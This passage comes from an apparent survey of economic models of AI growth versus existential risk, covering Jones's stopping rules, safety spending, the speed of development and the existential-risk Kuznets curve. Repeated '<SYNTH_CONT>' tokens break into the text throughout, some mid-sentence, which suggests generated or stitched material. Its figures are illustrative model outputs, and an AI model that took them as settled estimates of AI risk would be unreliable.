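| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The columns for infinite consumption describe a growth singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. If utility is logarithmic or less curved, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 2, a singularity raises utility from 6 to 7. If income would otherwise stand still, the planner should accept a risk of up to 14 percent (one in seven) for that gain. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, after discounting the future, so the limit falls to 7.1 percent.

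Halving mortality has a much larger effect. Jones discounts each future year by 1 percent for impatience, net of births, and by another 1 percent for mortality. At a total of 2 percent, the future is worth 50 years of benefits. If AI halves mortality, the total falls to 1.5 percent and the future is worth 67 years. A 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years offsets the gain, whatever the value of γ. As in Bostrom's calculation, longer lives can justify a large risk of extinction because the gain and the loss are both years of life.

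Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on mortality. When Jones lowers the rate of impatience from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the limit for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If mortality halves, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent. That result depends on using the same discount rate for people's own later years and for future generations. According to the revision notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones separated the two rates in April 2024, before the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared. In the revised model, as the economist Tom Houlden summarizes it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), an AI that brings a singularity and doubles a 100-year life expectancy is worth a risk of up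 to 25 percent if people discount their own futures at 1 percent a year.

### Forty years of risk in one draw

Jones's simple model has a yearly hazard but does not model the years one by one. The planner faces all 40 years of risk at the start, and if humanity survives, people immediately have the 55-fold income. This turns the yearly hazard into a one-shot risk of 33 percent, and the planner sets the size of that risk by choosing T.

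This shortcut does not change the planner's choice of T as long as g and λ are constant and there is no growth without AI. If the growth and the danger arrive year by year, the planner still stops when v(c) = g/λ. But the value of the gamble changes, because survivors have to wait to become rich, while people killed in year 30 have already had 30 years of rising income. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner's gain from the 40-year run falls from 12 percent to 9 percent.

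When the hazard changes over time, the order of the safer and more dangerous years also matters. Suppose one AI system has a hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 30 years and 2 percent after that, because it keeps acquiring dangerous abilities. Another has a hazard of 2 percent a year for ten years and 0.5 percent after that, because its developers learn to control it. Over 40 years each has a cumulative hazard of 0.35, so both have the same 30 percent risk in a one-shot model. But a planner with logarithmic utility would switch off the first system after 30 years, when the cumulative risk is 14 percent. Jones's rule would reject the second system at the start, when its hazard is highest, although a planner who looked ahead to the safer years would accept it. People who survived the first decade would have strong reason to keep it running.

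The model also assumes that switching AI off is possible, sacrifices only further growth, and ends the danger completely. Jones acknowledges that it leaves out investment in safety, which might lower the risk and could make it better to delay AI until further improvement is impossible. Like Bostrom's now-or-never rule, the model treats a chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of the same share of the population. Jones accepts that people who reject this could justify lower limits.

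### Russian roulette with inventions

An earlier model by Jones did take the risks one at a time. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2016, compares research to Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to look for a new idea. With probability 1 − p, the idea raises consumption by a proportion g, and with probability p it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worth the risk if, approximately,

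g > v(c) × p/(1 − p).

If v is 6, for example, an idea that would raise consumption by 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 1.6 percent.

If γ is below 1, the value of life rises only in proportion to consumption, so v stays constant. A society willing to accept the risk once will keep accepting it forever. If γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, until even a tiny p is too high and research stops. Logarithmic utility only delays this point.

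In Jones's model, the disaster kills one generation, but the next is born regardless, so the disaster is not an absorbing state for society. Each generation also ignores the interests of later ones. If the disaster meant permanent extinction and people cared about their descendants, they would have a further reason to stop running AI.

Jones found the simple model too pessimistic about technology, since research also produces vaccines and safer cars. In a fuller version, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. As society gets richer, more of them move to saving lives. Concern for safety might then slow consumption growth from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but would not stop it.

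### Growth without AI, pauses and larger populations

The simple model assumes no growth after AI is switched off. Houlden adds 2 percent growth a year outside the AI period and lets the risk accumulate over time. With 10 percent growth under AI, a 1 percent yearly risk and almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from 31 percent to 14 percent.

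Growth without AI favors stopping earlier for two reasons. AI adds less to growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving. With exactly logarithmic utility, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = (g − g0)/λ − g0/ρ,

where g0 is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the planner in this example stops after 16 years. At 2 percent the run lasts 10 years, and at 1 percent the planner never switches AI on. The discount rate had no effect in Jones's simple model, but here a patient planner is much more cautious, because ordinary growth will eventually make people rich without the risk.

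Houlden also considers a six-month pause before deployment that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, after which AI delivers 30 percent growth. The planner always runs AI for longer after the pause. But the pause improves expected welfare only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4 percent.

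When the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of it lowers the yearly risk by about 10 percent, Houlden finds that the best pause is 5 or 13 years, depending on the case. The 5-year pause reduces the yearly risk to 0.6 percent, and the 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27 percent. Lower discount rates favor longer pauses. Houlden's original finding that planners with more strongly curved utility should not pause at all is unreliable, because Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code had missed some of the best solutions. With corrected code, pausing is best in more cases.

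Safety progress during a pause thus favors both starting AI later and stopping it later. It does not necessarily reduce the total risk, because a planner with nearly logarithmic utility offsets the lower yearly risk by running AI for longer, as in the table above. To reduce the total risk, the planner would also have to limit how long AI runs.

A planner can accept much greater risks if AI also makes the population grow, perhaps through better medicine or the creation of digital minds. If the population grows at rate n while AI runs, and the planner is a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, then population growth offsets the hazard and Houlden's rule becomes v(c) = g/(λ − n). At a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, Jones's planner refused AI altogether. With the same risk and population growth of 1 percent a year, a total utilitarian with logarithmic utility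 runs AI for 40 years and accepts a 55 percent chance of extinction. If n is at least λ, the planner never has a reason to stop.

The LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) reaches a similar result with the adopt-or-never model. It notes that an AI able to double lifespans could probably change birth rates too. If AI raises population growth from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, the acceptable one-shot risk rises from Jones's 30 percent to 52 percent. At still higher growth rates, adopting AI is optimal in the model even when extinction is almost certain.

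To avoid this, harsimony treats extra people like extra consumption, with each addition worth less than the last. The acceptable risk falls to 36 percent with a logarithmic function of population, and to 8 percent with a more strongly curved one. These figures depend heavily on arbitrary choices, such as whether the calculation starts from a population of one or from today's, so they are better evidence of how much population ethics matters than of where the limit should be.

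harsimony also warns that a limit meant for one decision leads to ruin if people apply it again and again. A society that accepts a 30 percent risk at each of five turning points has a 17 percent chance of surviving them all.

### Paying to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The risk is a one-shot risk p that falls at the end of a period, usually ten years, after which the danger is over. Income does not depend on how cautious people are. If they spend a share s of GDP on safety each year until then, the best share satisfies

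s/(1 − s) = η × p × V.

Here η is the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. With p at 1 percent and η at only 0.01, Jones gets 1.8 percent of GDP.

In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what is removable. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only people now alive, and giving weight to one future generation as well raises the share to 29.5 percent. Jones compares these figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

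If the danger is 20 years away instead of ten, the best yearly share drops to 10.2 percent, because the spending can be spread over more years. If it is five years away, the share is 16.9 percent. In each case, all of the spending takes effect before any of the risk arrives. If the hazard ran throughout the period, a catastrophe could come before most of the spending had taken effect, so early spending would be worth more than late spending.

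Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

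The spending figures in the March 2025 draft look too high by the draft's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, yet Jones values removing half a percentage point at only 0.6 years' GDP. This is apparently because the formula compares the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one. When all ten years' costs are included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. It becomes positive once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent it is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, large spending on safety would still be justified.

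## How the speed of development changes total risk

Jones asks how long to run AI and how much to spend on making it safer, but takes the pace of progress as given. A government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know whether the same technologies carry less total risk when they arrive more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this by summing the hazard over levels of technology instead of years.

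### Adding up risk by level

Suppose that technology only ever advances, passing once through every level from today's upward, and that the hazard rate depends on nothing but the current level. All risk is then state risk. Write λ(A) for the hazard rate at level A, and r for the speed of progress in levels per year. The world spends 1/r years at each level, so each level adds λ(A)/r to the cumulative hazard H. In calculus this is a change of variables:

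H = ∫ λ dt = ∫ λ(A)/r(A) dA.

For example, suppose a world has 30 levels left to cross before it is permanently safe. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for the first ten levels, 1 percent for the next ten and 0.1 percent for the last ten. At one level a year, H is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent. At two levels a year it is 6 percent, and at half a level a year it is 21 percent. Doubling the speed only for the middle ten levels lowers the probability to 7 percent, which is most of the reduction from doubling it throughout.

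How much a pause adds to H also depends on where in development it happens. A one-year pause adds 0.001 in the early stretch and 0.01 in the middle.

### Speeding up, jumping ahead and standing still

If H is finite, any speed-up lowers it, because the world spends less time at some levels of technology and no more time at the others. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that because it removes only a finite amount from H. So as long as the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress cannot reduce the chance of long-run survival.

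A permanent speed-up can make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard rate is 10 percent a year divided by the level of technology, which is 10 in year 10. If technology rises by one level a year, the hazard rate in year t is proportional to 1/t, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If technology instead grows with the square of time, the hazard rate is proportional to 1/t², and the chance of catastrophe at any point after year 10 is about 10 percent.

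Faster progress can still make the near future more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year rises by 2 percent annually for some 25 years, until safety policy brings it down. They consider a sudden leap to the technology the world would otherwise have in ten years. The hazard rate jumps by 22 percent, and the chance of catastrophe over the next 15 years rises from about 1.7 to 2.1 percent. But the world skips ten years of risk, which lowers H by 0.011 and raises the probability of long-run survival from 65 to 65.7 percent.

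In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether the apparent danger of growth is an illusion of this kind. They add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology, which reverses the usual view that caution is for the distant future.

The result does not cover a burst of progress followed by a slowdown that cancels it. In the 30-level world, suppose technology jumps from level 5 to level 15 in year 5 and stays there until year 15, when the old schedule would have reached that level. The world then spends ten years rather than five at a hazard of 1 percent, and the total risk rises from 11 percent to 15 percent. A developer who races to a dangerous capability and then pauses there could therefore create more total risk than one who never raced.

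Permanent stagnation is the extreme case of slow progress. If technology stops at a level that carries any hazard, the hazard stays constant forever and H is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than today's, but humanity would face the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the world repeated that century often enough, they argue, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

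This conclusion depends heavily on judging each path by whether humanity survives forever. A world that stopped at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would last 10,000 years on average. If further progress permanently raised the hazard to 1 percent a year, it would last about 100 years. Neither world has any chance of surviving forever, so by that standard they are equally bad. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy in such cases.

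In the discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), an EA Forum post about an early draft of the paper, Benjamin Todd suggested that the expected number of lives might matter more than the chance of surviving indefinitely. In that case, it could be worth extending humanity's future even if extinction was inevitable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time seem dramatically more valuable than any world in which catastrophe is inevitable. This is a good reason to care about the chance of lasting safety, but someone who thinks that chance is tiny could still prefer to extend a future that ends in extinction.

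### When the danger comes from new inventions

The change of variables favors speed because the danger comes from having technologies, not from inventing them. In Bostrom's urn of inventions, drawing faster brings a fatal ball sooner but does not change whether it is among the next hundred. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post, riceissa, concluded that growth is neutral in the urn model and compared the problem to whether to walk or run in the rain. Running reduces the time spent under falling rain, but if the drops hung motionless, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

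Trammell and Aschenbrenner model step risk by making the hazard rate proportional to r^ζ, where r is again the speed of progress and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed affects danger. Each level takes 1/r years, so it adds an amount proportional to r^(ζ − 1) to H. Doubling the speed halves the time in every case, but the effect on total risk depends on ζ:

| Exponent ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Cumulative hazard at double speed |
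|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 29% lower |
| 1 | twice as high | unchanged |
| 2 | four times as high | doubled |

At ζ = 1, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way. Jones's models and the urn both have this property. Running experiments together rather than one after another raises their total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

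In AI development, ζ could plausibly exceed 1. A laboratory that trains its next model before it has finished testing the last one may repeat a mistake that testing would have caught, and several new systems may interact in ways nobody has studied. Shared precautions work in the other direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which reduces the risk from many biological experiments at once. Safety equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own.

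Gan assumes that ζ is 1 for AI, so slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk over an 18-month takeoff and splits the cumulative hazard of 1.386 equally between state and step risk.

If the takeoff lasted 36 months, and safety knowledge at each level of capability were no better, the state part would double and the total risk would be 88 percent. For a nine-month takeoff, the total risk would be 65 percent. An instantaneous takeoff would still have a risk of 50 percent, because speed does not affect the step part. In both papers, safety research continues during the extra months, which can make a slower takeoff safer than a faster one.

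The paper also places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months of the full-speed takeoff. If state risk makes up half of the hazard throughout, a one-month pause adds an average of about 0.01 to H during the first 15 months and about 0.17 during the last three. In both periods, the pause stops step risk only temporarily, because the same steps remain when it ends.

### Why stopping can be safest

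If all risk is step risk, a world that permanently stops developing technology faces no further danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that complete stagnation is then the safest path, even when ζ is below 1 and faster growth is safer than slower growth.

Suppose that 100 levels remain, that ζ is 0.5, and that the hazard is 0.2 percent a year at a speed of one level a year. Crossing the remaining levels at that speed takes 100 years and carries an 18 percent risk. At a quarter of the speed, the hazard rate halves but the crossing takes 400 years, so the risk rises to 33 percent. At a hundredth of the speed, the risk is 86 percent. If development stops completely, the hazard rate is zero, so there is no risk.

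The sudden change at zero comes from counting the risk of the whole crossing, however long it takes. At a hundredth of full speed, the crossing lasts 10,000 years. In the first century the world crosses only one level and faces a 2 percent risk, compared with 18 percent at full speed. Anyone concerned with this century could therefore prefer slow progress, even though the slow crossing is far more dangerous overall.

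Total risk also depends on whether a stop in development is permanent. Suppose that each of the next 50 inventions has a 1 percent chance of being fatal. The total risk is 39 percent whether the inventions take 50 years or 500. Stopping permanently after ten inventions reduces it to 10 percent, but if the stop ends after a generation and the other 40 are then made, it is still 39 percent.

### The safest speed

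In practice a transition to advanced AI would probably involve both kinds of risk. Suppose it takes T years, with a state risk of 0.005 for each year, and that step risk has ζ = 2. Crossing a technological distance of 1 in T years means a speed of 1/T, so the step hazard is 1/T² a year, or 1/T over the whole transition. The cumulative hazard is then

H = 0.005T + 1/T.

| Length of transition | State risk | Step risk | H | Probability of catastrophe |
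|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 20% |
| 10 years | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 13.9% |
| 14 years | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 13.2% |
| 20 years | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 13.9% |
| 50 years | 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 24% |

Total risk is lowest when the state risk added by an extra year equals the step risk it removes. This happens when 0.005 = 1/T², which gives a T of about 14 years. A society planning a five-year transition should therefore slow down, while one planning a 50-year transition should speed up. Total risk varies by less than a percentage point between 10 and 20 years, so a government would not need to find the best speed exactly.

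In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety. According to passages in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the revision, the safest rate can be finite if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

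2PM concludes that caution should mean steering rather than braking, and that risk "is outrun". This goes well beyond its result, which is that a positive safest speed exists. That speed can be slower than the present one, as it is for the society planning a five-year transition. The argument for acceleration also needs evidence that development is currently below the safest speed.

The safest speed can also be very slow. In the mixed example, the best length of transition in years is one divided by the square root of the yearly state risk, so a state risk a hundred times lower makes the best transition ten times longer. At the 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it would take 32 years. At 1 percent per century, a figure that Trammell used for illustration in 2020, it would take 100 years. The best length is infinite only if the state risk is zero.

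*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, takes a similar position in words. It agrees with the writer Lewis Anslow that people too readily treat technological stagnation as safe, since society may change even if its technology doesn't. But it describes the choice as between two risks, and says people who accept this can still disagree about whether to accelerate development, change the order in which technologies are developed, or shut development down.

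### When technologies do not all speed up together

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result concerns a general acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard arrives sooner by the same amount. But most proposals to slow AI concern one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

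They also construct a case in which acceleration is disastrous because safety does not speed up with technology. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)². If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 2 percent. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the risk is 17 percent within a century and 46 percent within a millennium, and catastrophe is certain eventually.

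AI could be such a case. riceissa cited an argument by Wei Dai that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort, and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If either is right, even a broad economic boom would bring dangerous AI forward by more than the means to control it.

Slowing only AI changes the order in which technologies arrive, which can also be harmful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a single step risk, after which the AI might prevent all other existential catastrophes. On this view, a delay exposes humanity to natural and human-made state risks for longer, and to step risks from other new technologies that arrive in the meantime. The amount of harm depends on how large those risks are and whether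 superintelligence would remove them.

The change of variables also assumes that the world will eventually reach every level, and that it can get to safety only by crossing them. A ban that kept a dangerous technology out of use forever while safer ones continued would remove that technology's whole contribution to H, which no finite speed of development can do. Safety might also come from something other than technology. In an extension of its main model, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the world a fixed chance each year of leaving the time of perils for a new regime, and considers a one-year pause in science that avoids that year's extinction risk.

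The effect of such a pause depends on what else it stops. Suppose each world has a 2 percent chance per year of escaping the danger. If worlds can still escape during a one-year pause, 2 percent of them do so before the danger begins, and total risk falls by 2 percent of its previous value. If the pause also stops whatever would have let them escape, total risk does not change.

### A low hazard now and a high peak ahead

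A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that the case for speed seems to assume that the hazard rate has already risen well toward its peak. If the hazard is low today and a very high peak lies ahead, as the commenter feared with AGI, stagnation might be better than continuing toward that peak.

riceissa had put numbers on a similar thought, starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 percent chance of human-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years. If growth stopped now, riceissa would remove the risks from unaligned AI and from unforeseen technologies and reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. That would leave between 0.3 and 4 percent.

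Trammell replied in May 2020 that Ord's figure is not the current hazard rate, because most of the risk comes from developments that Ord expects later in the century. Trammell guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the current rate is 1 percent per century, stopping growth would then reduce it from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, not from 20 percent to 1 percent.

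That corrects the estimate of today's hazard, but much of the objection still holds. On Trammell's figures, a world that stopped developing now would face a risk of 0.8 percent over the next century, against about 20 percent if it continued. The stopped world would take about 2,800 years to accumulate a 20 percent risk. Trammell's argument for continuing therefore holds only over longer periods than that, and only if the hazard after the peak is low enough to make up for the risk of getting there.

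But few people propose to stop for 2,800 years, and a temporary halt does not have the same advantage. If the world waits for a century and then passes through the same peak in the hazard rate at the same speed, it faces the original 20 percent risk plus the risk from the century of waiting. Waiting lowers the total risk only if it lowers the peak or makes passing through it safer. Another commenter, Alex HT, suggested that people who expect the hazard to fall during a halt may be imagining that safety research continues while everything else stops.

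## The existential-risk Kuznets curve

Passing through a peak in the hazard rate makes sense only if the hazard falls low enough afterwards. Economists have a general reason to think it might, since people pay more for safety as they get richer.

The idea comes from research on pollution. As a poor country industrializes, its air often gets dirtier, then cleaner once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who described a similar rise and fall in inequality. In *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), Nancy Stokey explained the pattern by the falling value of extra consumption. In her model, a poor society uses the dirtiest and most productive methods available, so pollution grows with the economy. Beyond a certain income, people give up some output for cleaner methods, and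 pollution falls while consumption keeps growing.

The existential-risk Kuznets curve has the same shape as the environmental one, but a falling hazard is not enough for survival. If the hazard of extinction falls too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/t, catastrophe is still certain eventually, whereas even a slow decline in pollution gives each generation cleaner air than the last.

### Consumption and safety as two industries

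Aschenbrenner applied Stokey's reasoning to existential risk in a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. The economy has a consumption sector and a safety sector. Safety goods include anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, from pollution control to laboratory containment and treaties on nuclear weapons. Each sector employs workers, who produce goods, and scientists, who improve its technology. If C is the world's total consumption and Z its total output of safety goods, the hazard rate is

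λ = δ̄ × C^ε × Z^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

If both sectors double in size, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, it rises by 7 percent. A society that always put the same share of its people into safety would then face an ever-growing hazard. To bring the hazard down, it has to keep moving people from consumption to safety. Whether it moves them fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility:

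| | Fixed share of people in safety | Best allocation, γ at or below 1 | Best allocation, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | survival possible | survival possible | survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | catastrophe certain | catastrophe certain | survival possible |
| ε far above β | catastrophe certain | catastrophe certain | catastrophe certain |

When ε is far above β, safety research cannot keep up with economic growth. Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year and consumption per person stays the same. The larger workforce expands both sectors by 1 percent, which raises the hazard by ε − β percent. More people also have more ideas, which raise the output of each safety worker by R percent, where R measures the returns to research. That lowers the hazard by β × R percent. If ε − β is greater than β × R, the hazard keeps rising even if nearly everyone works on safety.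 Ending population growth would not help, because in this model it also ends progress in safety technology and leaves the hazard constant.

Aschenbrenner cites estimates of R between 0.5 and 2. If R is 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 are enough to make catastrophe unavoidable, a case he considers "surprisingly possible". Nobody has measured ε or β. He infers that ε is larger than β because the risk of catastrophe has arguably grown over the past century, even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have grown too.

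The simulation assumes that ε is moderately above β and that γ is 1.5. With a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-run survival is 19.3 percent. Aschenbrenner then doubles population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years. The hazard rises faster, and even centuries later an observer would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also become rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner, and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. This gain depends on the extra wealth lasting. A 40-year boom followed by 40 years without population growth leaves people no richer in the end and lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

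### A planner who sacrifices nothing at first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced the two sectors with a single choice. Let A be the level of technology, measured by the highest consumption it makes possible, and let x be the share of this potential that people actually consume. Then

C = A × x

λ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

An x of 1 means people adopt every technology and take no precautions. A lower x can mean they ban risky production or spend money on protective measures such as pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how much new technology raises the hazard if x does not change, and β now measures how much the hazard falls when people give up consumption.

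Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. Substituting C/A for x gives λ = δ̄ × A^(α − β) × C^β, so if consumption stays constant while technology advances, the hazard falls as long as β exceeds α. A society can therefore always make itself safer by spending all of its new productive capacity on safety. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even then, and the only way to survive would be for consumption to shrink toward zero.

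A planner chooses x at each moment to maximize expected utility, discounting the future at rate ρ. Write v for the value of civilization's future, as the planner sees it. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs 1 percent of C × u′(C), and with utility of curvature γ, C × u′(C) equals C^(1 − γ). The same sacrifice lowers the hazard by β percent, which is worth 1 percent of β × λ × v. The planner therefore gives up nothing while

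C^(1 − γ) > β × λ × v,

and afterwards gives up just enough to keep the two sides equal.

At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them. The hazard is also low, and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore leaves x at 1, and the hazard rises by α percent for every 1 percent of growth. If γ is above 1, growth steadily lowers the left side and raises the right side. When the two sides are equal, the planner begins to sacrifice consumption, and the hazard starts to fall.

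The switch to spending on safety is unrealistically abrupt, since the hazard peaks as soon as the spending starts. People already spend something on safety. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because regulation also makes people forgo consumption. In a variant of the model, the first precautions are extremely effective, so the planner takes some from the beginning. Spending on safety then grows while the hazard is still rising, and the curve peaks smoothly, though its long-run behavior is the same as in the original model.

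### Why γ has to exceed 1

Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, the hazard is

λ = C^(1 − γ) / (β × v).

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become, so the value of the future, v, levels off. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1 − γ) shrinks exponentially and the hazard falls with it. The cumulative hazard is finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

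If γ is 1, C^(1 − γ) is always 1, so only a growing v can lower the hazard. With logarithmic utility and exponential growth, v rises linearly and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow to keep the probability of eventual catastrophe below 1. If γ is below 1, C^(1 − γ) and v grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite studies of labor supply and investment that put γ above 1, and they treat values up to 2 as standard. A γ only slightly above 1 gives a finite total but a very slow decline. In the long run, the hazard falls at the rate

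g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. With g at 2 percent a year, α at 1 and β at 2, the decline is about 0.1 percent a year for a γ of 1.1, 0.4 percent for 1.5 and 0.7 percent for 2. Even with extremely curved utility it cannot exceed 2 percent.

Growth also has to be fast enough. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, and γ were 1.5, survival would require k above 5.

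### A curve that takes centuries

The published simulation uses a γ of 1.5, 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate, an α of 1 and a β of 2. Year 0 stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so today is year 75. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the remaining constants so that the hazard is roughly 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around year 100, and a year of life is worth four years of consumption. The chance of surviving from today onward is then about 65 percent. The values are illustrative, not a forecast, and some were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

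The model's equations give approximately this path:

| Years from now | Potential consumption given up | Consumption compared with today | Hazard per year | Chance that catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | same | 0.11% | 0% |
| 25 | none | 1.6 times | 0.18% | 3% |
| 50 | 27% | 2 times | 0.16% | 7% |
| 125 | 71% | 3.5 times | 0.11% | 16% |
| 325 | 97% | 17 times | 0.04% | 27% |
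| Ever | | | | 35% |

The hazard returns to today's level about a century after its peak. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, when people are already making large sacrifices. The optimistic figure of 65 percent therefore depends mostly on how people behave in the 22nd century and later. By the end of the table, people forgo nearly everything their technology could produce, though they still consume 17 times as much as people do today.

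A ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. The entire gain comes from skipping a decade of hazard, because the planner would have sacrificed nothing for safety in those years.

Expecting faster growth can also lead people to take more precautions now, because the future they stand to lose is worth more. A lasting increase in wealth can affect safety about as much as a lasting increase in patience. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner calculated that for fairly rich people with a γ of 2, doubling consumption raises concern for safety as much as halving the discount rate from 2 percent to 1. With a γ of 1.1, the same doubling is equivalent only to lowering the rate from 2 percent to 1.87. Philosophers who worry about the distant future usually try to persuade people to discount it less. Aschenbrenner suggests that making people richer might have a similar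 effect without changing their values.

Optimal policy also changes the results for step risk. Without any policy response, faster development lowers total risk only if ζ, the exponent that measures how strongly speed raises the hazard, is below 1. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. But this result assumes that every precaution is shared, like wastewater monitoring. If two laboratories run dangerous experiments in the same year, halving consumption for that year halves the risk from both. If they run them in consecutive years, consumption must be halved for two years to get the same reduction.

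In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads people to accept severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that the paper does not support opposition to heavy AI regulation.

### Whether sacrifice can reduce the risk

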